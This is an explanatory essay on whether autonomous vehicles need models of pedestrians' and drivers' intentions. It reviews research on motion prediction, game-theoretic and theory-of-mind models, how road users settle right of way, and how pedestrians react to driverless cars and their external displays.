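# Do autonomous vehicles need models of human intention to drive safely?

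## What would it mean for a car to model human intention?

An autonomous vehicle uses software to do all the driving within permitted conditions, such as the mapped part of a city. A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers. These vehicles share the street with people who constantly adjust to one another. For example, a driver slows so that a van can pull out, or a pedestrian waits at the kerb for a gap. Human drivers manage much of this by guessing what other people are trying to do. Experts disagree about whether an autonomous vehicle has to do the same. It might drive safely enough by forecasting motion, keeping its speed down and following the rules.

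The dispute is partly about what "modelling intention" and "need" mean. "Modelling intention" can mean anything from estimating the chance that a pedestrian will cross to working out what the pedestrian believes about the car. A car might "need" such a model to avoid hitting people, to get anywhere, or to drive as the law and other people expect.

### How the software drives

Engineers usually divide driving into perceiving, predicting and planning. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, describes its system in that order. The company first maps an area down to its lane markers and kerbs. The vehicle then combines cameras, radar and lidar (laser pulses whose echoes give distance) to locate itself on the map and detect the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. The software predicts several possible paths for each of them, and a component called the planner chooses the vehicle's own path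 and speed. Separate backup systems watch for objects ahead and behind, and can brake if the main system fails to respond.

In older designs, each stage is a separate program that passes a fixed summary to the next. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the information lost between stages as one of the design's basic weaknesses. If the perception stage passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is staring at a phone.

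Newer systems pass on richer, learned summaries. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component predicts what other road users will do and also generates paths for the car, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe something closer to a single network that goes from camera images to driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* plays down the contrast, citing Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, not its layout. A network trained end to end can still have distinct parts, so you can't tell from the label whether a given car makes a separate prediction of what people will do.

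### Five models of one pedestrian

As a car approaches a woman standing at the kerb, away from any marked crossing, its software could represent her in at least five ways, each richer than the one before.

The simplest model assumes constant velocity. The program takes a pedestrian's last two positions and assumes that she will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. If she is standing still, it predicts that she will stay there indefinitely. If she is walking up to the kerb, it predicts that she will walk straight into the road, which most people don't do. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, nevertheless found that this model beat the best neural networks of the day. On footage of 1,950 pedestrians, its forecasts for the next 4.8 seconds were off by 0.39 m on average, against 0.44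 m and 0.45 m for two leading networks. But the footage came from campuses and walking zones, where most people keep walking as they were. In one scene the team examined, the worst forecast was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned. Stepping off a kerb from a standstill is the same kind of sudden change, and errors in predicting it barely affect an average taken mostly over steady walkers.

A model can directly predict whether a pedestrian will cross. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes 16 video frames, about half a second, along with the pedestrian's posture and the car's speed. From these it estimates the probability that the person will cross one to two seconds later. The network was right 92% of the time on PIE, a standard set of videos filmed from a moving car.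 On the harder portion of another set, JAAD, it scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) point out that most papers on "intention prediction" predict whether a pedestrian will cross, which is an event, while an intention is a state of mind that nobody can observe. A pedestrian may want to cross during the whole minute she spends waiting. To measure intention itself, the PIE researchers had to ask human viewers whether the people in the clips seemed to want to cross, and then average the answers. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four networks against those ratings and got accuracies between 70% and 76%. About 75% of the test samples were labeled "intends to cross", so a program that always gave that answer would have done about as well.

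The third model is an interaction-aware forecast, which allows for the woman changing her behaviour in response to the car. It gives a separate probability that she steps out for each thing the car might do, perhaps 5% if the car holds its speed and 80% if it visibly slows, whereas a plain crossing probability is the same whatever the car does next. The planner can then compare the likely results of its options. A network can learn this pattern from recordings without an account of why she behaves as she does.

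Theory of mind adds an account of why people act as they do, by modelling the goals, beliefs or preferences behind their actions. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, review methods that list a person's possible destinations, work out how someone heading for each would move, and compare the results with what the person does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the person's movements is proportional to the probability of those movements given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from recorded behaviour and infers the goals or preferences that would explain it. Modelling goals is useful because they persist when circumstances change. If a woman is crossing the street to catch a bus and the gap in the traffic closes, she still wants her bus,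 and will look for the next gap or walk to the lights. This approach requires a list of candidate goals and an assumption that people pursue them more or less sensibly.

A car may not need to model what people are thinking. Wann argues in *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* that drivers never have access to other people's thoughts, only to their behaviour, and that a simple set of assumptions tied to visible cues may be enough. Such cues include a child who has let go of a parent's hand and an adult wearing earbuds who reaches the kerb without having looked down the road. Wann calls this a "theory of road users" and considers it closer to perceiving what others are about to do than to theory of mind. Wann bases the proposal on observations of drivers and does not test it.

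Recursive reasoning, the richest of the five, adds what the woman thinks the car will do. She may step out because she expects it to brake, and she may expect that because she thinks its software has detected her. Camara and colleagues point out that this can go on forever, since she can also have a belief about the car's belief about her belief. Game theory avoids this regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would do better by changing only its own. Another approach assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. In *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024), the car has to estimate how many steps ahead a pedestrian thinks.

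Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put the game-theoretic version on a real vehicle. In their model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot, and on each turn both choose to go fast or slow. They lose time if they are delayed, and a crash gives both a large penalty, also measured in seconds. Solving the game gives each side a probability of yielding that rises as the two get closer but never reaches certainty. Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each, and their behaviour fitted the model closely. In the best fit, however, a crash was only as bad for a pedestrian as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an intrusion on their personal space as well as a collision. The vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s, the volunteers had to take tiny steps, and a human passenger could cut the motors, so the result is a poor guide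 to what people do in front of a car at 30 mph.

### Models that nobody wrote down

In all five cases, an engineer could point to the part of the software that makes the prediction. A car can also have a model of other people without any such part. In *Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) define a driver model as a collection of "(not necessarily explicit) assumptions" about how drivers perceive, decide and act. By that definition, nearly every planner has one. For example, a planner that pulls out in front of a bus contains the implicit assumption that the bus will slow down.

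*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies trained by self-play, meaning in simulation against copies of themselves, without human driving data. The policies relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. Nobody had programmed that expectation, which presumably came from practising with partners that did cooperate.

Researchers can look for implicit models by probing, which means training a very simple classifier to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, recovered route intent from a driving network with 98.3% accuracy, but that appears to be the car's own route. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed for where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and found that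 they could read more of this information from the networks than from the raw inputs. In near-collisions, though, the information about the critical vehicle often appeared too late. When the team corrected a mistaken prediction inside the network, the plan they could decode from it shifted towards a safer path, which is decent evidence that the networks use these predictions rather than merely contain them.

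Jeon and colleagues found that the networks forecast only vehicles' positions, which falls well short of an implicit theory of mind. Still, the finding shows that the lack of a prediction module proves little about whether a car predicts. Good driving scores don't prove much either, because the same networks drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made the task easier.

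### Intentions and conventions

Knowing what everyone wants is not always enough to predict what will happen. When two drivers meet at a bridge too narrow for both, each knows the other wants to cross, but they still have to work out who goes first. They need a social convention, a shared and often unwritten expectation about who does what on the road. Wann describes one for bridges like this when queues have formed, in which a driver lets two or three oncoming vehicles through and then takes a turn while the next oncoming vehicle waits.

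The same is true of the woman at the kerb. Where there is no crossing, convention has her wait for a gap. In many places, the car has to stop for her at a marked crossing, even though her intention is the same. A planner that estimated her intention perfectly but didn't account for the convention would get one of the two cases wrong.

Traffic law only partly determines how drivers should interact. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing lanes in a traffic jam, where the law forbids collisions but doesn't specify how drivers should make room for one another. Yu and colleagues list reasoning about other people's intentions separately from reasoning with traffic regulations and with social common sense. Their example of common sense is a ball that rolls into the road. The car should slow down because a child may be running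 after the ball, even though the car can't yet see anyone whose intention it could estimate.

Conventions can also arise among agents that don't model anyone's goals. Cars trained by self-play, for example, might settle into habits peculiar to a single training run. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests for this by pairing policies from separate runs and by placing policies among recorded human traffic. The gains from its method held up, so run-specific habits did not explain them in this case.

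### Three senses of "need"

The first concern is collisions. In the example of the woman at the kerb, the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and is 25 m away when she steps out in front of it. The software takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is speed, t is reaction time and a is deceleration. The car travels 6.7 m before braking and 18 m while braking, so it stops after 24.7 m, just short of her.

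If the car responds one second later, it travels 20.1 m before it begins to brake, has 4.9 m left, and hits her at about 11.4 m/s, not much slower than its initial speed. If it had been going 10 m/s (22 mph) with the same late response, it would have travelled 15 m before braking and another 10 m while braking, stopping in time but with no distance to spare.

Knowing earlier and driving slower can therefore substitute for each other, and the formula gives the trade-off. The car can stop within 25 m from up to about 13.5 m/s if it responds promptly, but only from up to 10 m/s if it responds late. If a prediction had made it respond half a second before she left the kerb, it could have stopped from 18.5 m/s (41 mph). This is why a forecast one or two seconds ahead is worth so much effort. But unlike a low speed, which helps whatever she intends, a forecast helps only when it is right, and formal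 worst-case safety rules build on this difference.

Driving slowly limits progress. If she steps out 10 m ahead instead of 25, even a car with the prompt response must be going no faster than 7.8 m/s (17 mph) to avoid hitting her. A car that relied on caution alone would have to crawl past everyone standing near a kerb, though nearly all of them will stay where they are. Soni and Fox also describe the "freezing robot problem": once pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields, they step in front of it whenever they like, and it may hardly move. More caution makes this worse. Their remedy is a car that keeps a small chance of not yielding, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of never hitting anyone. Theory-of-mind planners might offer a gentler remedy by distinguishing people who want to cross from those who are merely standing there.

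A car can also avoid every collision, keep moving, and still drive in a way that other people find wrong. Wann imagines an autonomous vehicle that changes lane on a motorway with an ample gap behind it. A driver approaching much faster in that lane, perhaps above the limit, has to brake and sees the move as obstruction. The manoeuvre was legal and safe, but a considerate human driver might have waited. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car that waits a rigid three seconds at every stop sign, leaving the people around it wondering why it doesn't go. They don't want autonomous vehicles to break the law to fit in, but their example and Wann's show that obeying it isn't always enough to meet other people's expectations. A planner can follow much of the written law without any psychology, but to meet those expectations it has to capture, explicitly or in its weights, what drivers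 and pedestrians on that road take for granted.

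## How do drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first?

Drivers and pedestrians mostly settle who goes first by how they move. Researchers separate explicit communication, such as a wave, a nod or flashed headlights, from implicit communication, which is movement that also shows what someone is about to do. For example, a driver who brakes early for a pedestrian also lets her know that she can go. If people rely mainly on speed and position, an autonomous vehicle's sensors already measure most of what it needs. Otherwise, it would have to recognise waves and glances, and perhaps find some way to answer them.

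### Waves, glances and braking

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six crossing places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. In each encounter, one observer watched the pedestrian while another watched the approaching driver. Fewer than 1% of drivers honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. But 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, and on average across the sites 80% slowed down or stopped before crossing.

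The figure for drivers' gestures covers only the 475 encounters in which the observers noted what the driver's hands were doing. They did not record eye contact, because pilot observations had shown that nobody could establish it with certainty. The team questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed, and 27% said they had used eye contact to signal that they wanted to go. All six sites had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing on slower streets and when each side is waiting for the other. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, filmed busy traffic and similarly found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that the motion of vehicles mattered more.

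Pedestrians often seem to overestimate how well they can see drivers through a windscreen. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey in which 66% of respondents said they try to make eye contact with drivers when they cross, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The researchers then showed them photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 m, in nine kinds of light. They asked one group whether there was a driver in the car, and 71% of the answers were "I can't see". They asked another group where the driver was looking, and 87% of the answers were "I can't see". The remaining answers about the driver's gaze were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. After the test, only 53% still believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen.

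AlAdawy and colleagues also claim that, at 25 mph, more than 99% of pedestrians would start crossing before they could see the driver's eyes. They calculated this figure from the photographs and earlier data on the gaps that pedestrians accept, without watching anyone cross. Their reasoning also works best for a car that keeps its speed. When a car is 5 m away and moving very slowly, a pedestrian has more time to look, and participants said the driver's gaze was visible about 40% of the time at that distance.

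Eye contact seems to affect both pedestrians and drivers. *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022) describes an experiment in which people watched a video and held down a key while they felt safe to cross. They held it down more when the driver looked at them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* reports a field experiment at pedestrian crossings in which more drivers stopped for people who looked them in the eye. The researchers suggested that a stare might work as a silent order to stop. So a pedestrian's gaze may influence a driver even if the pedestrian can't see the driver looking back.

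Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, studied recordings of drivers giving way and found more gestures where the right of way was unclear than where rules settled it. Drivers gestured to sort out who should go, and pedestrians mostly to say thank you. An autonomous car could safely ignore the thanks, but the drivers' gestures are more of a problem because they occur where a planner has the least other information.

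Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* describes an American study in which the driver and the pedestrian exchanged cues in 60% of encounters. The study counted movement and gaze as cues along with waving, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 4% and 6% who gestured in Europe. The exchange was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, presumably because people already knew what to do from the markings and signs.

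### Five behaviours to explain

Movement can only settle who goes first if each side draws some conclusion from it. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, tried to work out how much psychology this takes. They started from five things that drivers and pedestrians are known to do:

- A driver who is giving way brakes harder than necessary and stops well short of the pedestrian (short-stopping).
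- A driver who is not giving way speeds up (priority assertion).
- A pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way (yield acceptance hesitation).
- A pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not giving way (gap acceptance hesitation).
- A pedestrian sets off before a car that is giving way has come to a full stop (early yield acceptance).

The team then built simulated drivers and pedestrians who repeatedly choose how to adjust their speed. Each picks the adjustment with the highest value. Making progress raises the value, while effort, being on a collision course and breaking a priority rule lower it. In a first round, the team compared 36 versions of the model to see which could produce the five behaviours at all, rather than tuning one model to fit a set of recordings. They ran the most complex versions with 100,000 combinations of settings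 each.

In the simplest version, drivers and pedestrians are averse to collisions but look only half a second ahead and have no model of what the other person intends. This version reproduced two of the five behaviours, pedestrians' hesitation in front of a yielding car and their early start, although they tended to start too early. Drivers never stopped short or asserted priority, and pedestrians didn't hesitate in front of a car that kept going.

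Markkula and colleagues next added a theory of mind. Depending on the version, each simulated person inferred the other's intention from how the other was moving or from what would be best for the other. In the most elaborate version, each person also considered how their own next move would change what was best for the other. Some versions reproduced the missing hesitation, but none produced short-stopping or priority assertion, however the team set the parameters.

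The half-second horizon caused the problem. If a driver brakes harder by an extra 1 m/s², then half a second later the car is about 12 cm further back and 0.5 m/s slower than it would have been. This makes almost no difference to a pedestrian's prospects over that half second, so the simulated driver's theory of mind predicts that she will behave the same way whatever the driver does.

So the team made the simulated people look further ahead. Each person now estimates the value of going first and of going second over the whole foreseeable future, with earlier rewards counting for more. Extra braking by the driver now clearly raises the value of going first for the pedestrian. The driver, who has already slowed down, wants her to cross soon, so the driver brakes a little more to make her more likely to go, and ends up stopping short. This version also produced priority assertion, but less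 than real drivers show.

### How the model weighs a response

The model gives each possible action a value with this equation:

V(a) = Σ P(b|a) × V(a|b)

Here a is the driver's action and b is the pedestrian's, and each can either cross first or wait. V(a|b) is how good a is for the driver if the pedestrian does b. P(b|a) is the probability that she does b, given that the driver does a. The sum is over her possible actions.

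Some invented numbers show how this leads to short-stopping.

| Driver's action | Value if she crosses first | Value if she waits | Chance that she crosses first | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake just enough | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Brake harder | 0.5 | 0.0 | 90% | 0.45 |

Braking harder is the driver's better choice because it makes the better outcome more likely, even though braking gently would leave the driver better off whatever the pedestrian did. If she had a 50% chance of crossing first either way, braking harder would have an expected value of only 0.25, and no driver would choose it. A planner that assumes the car's braking doesn't affect her chance of crossing therefore has no reason to brake harder. It needs an interaction-aware forecast, which accounts for that effect.

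It is less obvious that the car needs a theory of mind. The model calculates P(b|a), the probability that the pedestrian does b if the car does a, from how much she would gain from each option. The more she would gain from crossing, the more likely she is to cross. But the equation works just as well with a probability that a neural network has learned from recordings.

The model's theory of mind is also quite simple. The simplest version that reproduced the behaviours left out the part that infers intentions from observed movement. Its driver accounts for the pedestrian's position and speed, but otherwise assumes that she wants to make progress without being hit and will probably act accordingly. This version doesn't represent what she has noticed, what she believes about the driver, or what she thinks the driver believes about her.

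The one drawback of the longer view was that pedestrians no longer hesitated in front of cars that kept going. Markkula and colleagues restored this hesitation by making perception noisy, so that a pedestrian can't tell exactly when a car will arrive. Her estimate is as likely to be too early as too late, but she gains little if the car arrives later than she thought, and it may hit her if it arrives sooner. This uncertainty makes carrying on look worse, so she slows down. It also explains why people who do go ahead often walk faster than they need to, and neither explanation involves theory of mind.

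### Two tests in simulators

Markkula and colleagues compared the model with two sets of data from virtual reality. In the first experiment, 60 people stood at the edge of a simulated one-lane road and decided whether to cross between two cars. The cars travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph, two to five seconds apart, and in half the trials the second car slowed to let the person cross. Across 7,200 trials, people tended to cross either soon after the first car had passed or, if the second car was giving way, once it had almost stopped.

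Only versions of the model that combined two further assumptions predicted these two peaks. The first is that people improve their estimate of where a car is by combining each glance with what they expected to see. The second is evidence accumulation, the idea that people commit to an action only once enough evidence for it has built up over time. The team did not fit the model to these trials but did use them to choose between versions, so the first experiment was not an entirely independent test.

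The second experiment put 32 pairs of people in a shared virtual street, with one of each pair in a driving simulator and the other on foot. The researchers asked both to imagine that they were late for a meeting, and varied how far away the car was when the pedestrian reached the kerb and whether there was a zebra crossing. In 1,280 encounters, who went first depended on both the distance and the crossing. Two interacting copies of the model reproduced this pattern well.

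Who went first is a fairly coarse outcome, so a model could predict it correctly and still be wrong about how people reached it. The team also had to exclude settings in which a simulated driver or pedestrian stopped and never started again.

Markkula and colleagues say that a different theory might explain the same data just as well, and that people might rely on simple perceptual rules, "perhaps without any internal representation at all". They think such rules would still have to be very complicated to cover all the behaviours. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a model complicated enough to cover them must include anyone's goals.

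### Expecting others to follow the rules

Newer models of human road users put more weight on norms, meaning both traffic rules and social conventions. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, developed with researchers at Waymo, of how drivers react in emergencies. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that people act to avoid surprises, meaning observations they neither expected nor wanted. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts how the next few seconds might go. Surprise accumulates as it predicts unwanted outcomes, and when the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

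Physics alone was a poor guide to what other vehicles would do. Any oncoming car could swerve across the line, and a driver who reacted to every such possibility would keep dodging cars that were staying in their lane. The model therefore treats a path as less likely if it would make the other vehicle break the rules more than it already does. Once a car has crossed the line, staying on the wrong side doesn't increase the violation, so the simulated driver stops assuming that the car will follow the rules.

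Expecting other drivers to follow the rules can lead to a crash. In a driving-simulator study in Leeds, an oncoming car veered towards participants at one of three angles, and at the middle angle most of them crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs at that angle, partly because it predicted that the car would return to its own lane. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a junction where another car ignores a give-way sign. In one run, the simulated driver begins to lose trust after three seconds, when the other car could obey the sign only by braking hard. The simulated driver brakes two seconds later. In another run, it brakes too late and the cars collide.

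Neither model represents what the other driver wants. The 2025 version assumes that the other vehicle won't react, yet it matched much of what people did in emergencies. This is some evidence that people can avoid collisions using physics and norms alone. But the other cars in the experiments followed a fixed path regardless of what the participant did, so understanding the other driver's intentions, or trying to influence them, would have helped little.

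Evidence accumulation models can work with even less. In the usual version, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, and then the person acts. For a pedestrian, the evidence might be the time until a car arrives. Someone who starts closer to the "go" boundary needs less evidence to go, so the starting point could be one way to represent an expectation that cars give way at a zebra crossing. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. Several found that accumulation describes the timing of people's responses better than a fixed delay does. But these models do not consistently outperform other kinds, and most of the publications never tested them on new data.

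All of these models assume something about norms, and real norms are looser than the written rules. At the zebra crossing in Munich, Lee and colleagues found that 73% of vehicles slowed down for the pedestrian and 55% stopped, although the pedestrian had priority. Lee and Domeyer describe a German study of junctions where road users must give way to traffic from the right. People were more willing to give up their priority when they were turning right or had arrived later, and cyclists disregarded the rule more often than drivers did. The rule therefore gives a planner useful information, but a planner that took it as certain would be wrong fairly often.

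### What a machine could do differently

If human drivers do rely on a theory of mind, they might need it because of limits that a machine doesn't share. In one emergency simulated by Schumann and colleagues, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to make a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. Software doesn't need that last step, and a car that reacts sooner has less need to predict what others will do.

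Planning matters too. When the team let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, crashes with the car veering at the middle angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%, even though the driver understood other people no better than before.

A machine can also copy a behaviour without copying the reasoning behind it. Drivers may stop short because they have worked out how a pedestrian will respond, but an engineer who knows that stopping short helps can program a car to brake early and leave a few extra metres. The pedestrian will see the same movement. The difficulty is deciding when the car should do this, because a car that stops short for someone who is waiting at the kerb for a friend will hold up traffic for nothing.

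These studies are more relevant to a car's progress and other people's expectations than to collisions. In Markkula and colleagues' work, the version with no theory of mind was already built to avoid collisions, but it lacked the small adjustments people make to encourage or discourage one another. A car without these adjustments might be safe but still slow and awkward to deal with.

An autonomous car shares the road with people who behave in these ways, however its software works. If pedestrians treat it like any other car, they will take its braking as a sign of what it is about to do. Markkula and colleagues point out that most prediction software estimates what a pedestrian will do in the next few seconds as if the car were only observing, although the car's own movements help determine what the pedestrian does.

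## What changes for pedestrians when the car has no driver?

If pedestrians mostly go by how a car moves, removing the driver should make little difference to them. Drivers rarely wave or nod to them, and pedestrians often can't make eye contact through the windscreen. But people may also expect software to behave differently from a human driver. Someone who doubts that the car has detected them will hang back, while someone who is sure it will brake can walk straight out. A planner trained on ordinary traffic could therefore overestimate or underestimate how readily pedestrians will cross in front of a driverless car.

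### Drivers disguised as car seats

In 2015, California still required a human in the driver's seat of any self-driving car on public streets, so a team at Stanford University hid the driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Ghost Driver*). The driver looked out through black fabric and steered with the lower part of the wheel. The team also put a lidar, radars and cameras on the car as props, along with stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

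Researchers drove the car at two places on campus, a car park exit where pedestrians have the right of way and a traffic circle full of cyclists. At the exit, a coordinator radioed the hidden driver so that the car arrived just as someone was about to cross. Cameras recorded 67 people, and interviewers questioned 30 of them afterwards. Of those 30, 24 had noticed that the car appeared to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself.

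Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day. That day, to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection, the team had the car approach faster, brake later and, after stopping, move forward again just as the pedestrian was about to step out. The two people looked for a driver who could clear up the confusion before they walked around the car. Others slowed down or stopped to see what it would do. Pedestrians coped without a driver as long as the car's motion made sense.

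This was a first trial of the method, and the team ran no comparison with a visible driver. They judged from the videos that people crossed normally. The pedestrians were on a Silicon Valley campus, where many would have known about self-driving cars.

A Dutch experiment made a more careful but less realistic comparison. According to Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology, 26 students stood beside a closed stretch of road and watched cars approach in 20 scenarios. Some cars had an attentive driver, some had a "driver" reading a newspaper, and some also carried "self-driving" signs. For safety, the students did not cross but indicated their critical gap, the shortest gap in which they would still have been willing to cross. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* reports that the type of vehicle did not significantly change this gap, although with 26 people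 the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

Later hidden-driver studies did find differences, mainly in how people look at the car and feel about it. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands. Groups looked at a hidden-driver car for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at a normal car for less time. In a follow-up with 101 people watching videos online, fewer people believed that the car was autonomous. The only significant predictor of that belief was noticing the empty seat.

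Reactions also vary by place. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* describes work in Mexico by some of the same researchers. In Mexico City, some pedestrians nudged their friends towards the car or walked directly in front of it. In more rural Colima, people were more likely to let it go first. One person in the Netherlands said, "We were trying to run away from it." A planner tuned to pedestrians in one city might therefore predict their behaviour poorly in another, at least while the cars are new there. None of these studies followed people through repeated encounters, so they can't show how pedestrians behave once they are used to driverless cars.

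### Displays that announce what the car will do

Designers have proposed many ways to replace the missing driver's signals, including light strips, text and faces on the outside of the car. Researchers call these external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested three eHMIs on roads on the University of Nottingham campus, using a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver. A researcher in the back seat, who looked like a passenger, worked the displays by hand.

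The most human-like display was a face on the bonnet. Its eyes turned towards a waiting pedestrian, then it smiled and showed the words "I am giving way" in a speech bubble. Another display showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The most abstract was a strip above the windscreen on which a light moved from side to side, like an eye, and blinked. None of the displays included an instruction to cross, in line with British guidance that drivers must not wave pedestrians across. The team also drove the same route with the displays switched off.

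They analysed video of 520 pedestrians at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. More than 80% kept a steady pace as they crossed, whichever display the car had, and only four people crossed behind it. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before deciding and 10 said it had influenced them. When asked what information had mattered most, respondents gave the car's speed, distance or position in about 80% of answers and the display in 16%.

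The face affected how people crossed, but not in an obviously useful way. People took 8.5 seconds to cross in front of it, compared with 7.6 seconds with no display, and their glances at the car lasted 2.9 seconds instead of 1.9. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, and some pedestrians stopped to take photographs. The displays with words seem to have done more to make people comfortable. Of the 23 people who rated each of them, 12 trusted the face's message at least somewhat and 16 trusted the plain one, compared with 5 of the 18 who rated the light strip. Pedestrians also still gestured at the car when they could see no driver. Forty-seven waved thanks, but nine signalled that they wanted to cross, which real software would have had to notice.

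The car in Nottingham gave way to everyone, so the trial could not show what happens when a display and the car's motion disagree. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee et al., 2024) tested this more safely in virtual reality, with 30 participants and simulated cars that yielded only some of the time. Participants could tell from the braking alone which cars were yielding. But once they were familiar with a display, they were more likely to cross when they saw it, even if the car was not going to stop.

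*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey based on imagined encounters, found that a display led to earlier and more confident crossings, as well as higher ratings of safety and trust. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the behavior observed in Nottingham, where most pedestrians made their crossing decision before seeing the display.

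Displays are most likely to be useful when pedestrians can't learn much from the car's motion. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites studies in which displays helped most when the car was moving slowly or its intention was otherwise hard to see. It proposes deciding whether to show a message based on how well the car and the pedestrian are cooperating at that moment. To do this, the car has to estimate what the pedestrian is trying to do, so such a display would add to its need for a model of intention. In most other situations, pedestrians can already get the same information from a car that brakes early and clearly. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also questions whether explicit displays are needed.

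### A game of chicken

Driverless cars could also create a problem if pedestrians come to trust them completely. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that pedestrians today usually let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. An autonomous vehicle will be neither drunk nor distracted, and it will follow the law, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" if the car has room to brake.

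Millard-Ball compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. For a pedestrian meeting a car, the payoffs might look like this:

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | +1 | −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing first, loses 1 if both the pedestrian and the car wait, loses 100 in a crash, and gets 0 by waiting while the car goes. If p is the chance that the car goes, stepping out is worth (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p, on average, and waiting is worth −(1 − p), or p − 1. Stepping out is therefore the better choice when p is below 1 in 51.

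Suppose one driver in 20 would fail to stop. Stepping out is then worth about −4 and waiting about −1, so the pedestrian should wait. If the car were driven by software that failed to stop once in 10,000 times, stepping out would be worth almost +1, and the pedestrian should step out every time.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad a crash is. If a crash counts as a loss of C instead of 100, stepping out is the better choice when p is below 2/(C + 2). Most people would consider being run over much more than 100 times as bad as having to cross second. With C at a million, the chance that the car goes would have to be below about 1 in 500,000. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore requires cars to be extremely reliable and pedestrians to be confident that they are. The table also has both sides choose at the same moment, whereas a real pedestrian can put a foot in the road, watch whether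 the car slows, and step back if it doesn't. That makes testing a car much less risky than the table suggests.

Millard-Ball expects traffic in dense city centres to slow as a result. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could accept the change and give pedestrians more street space.

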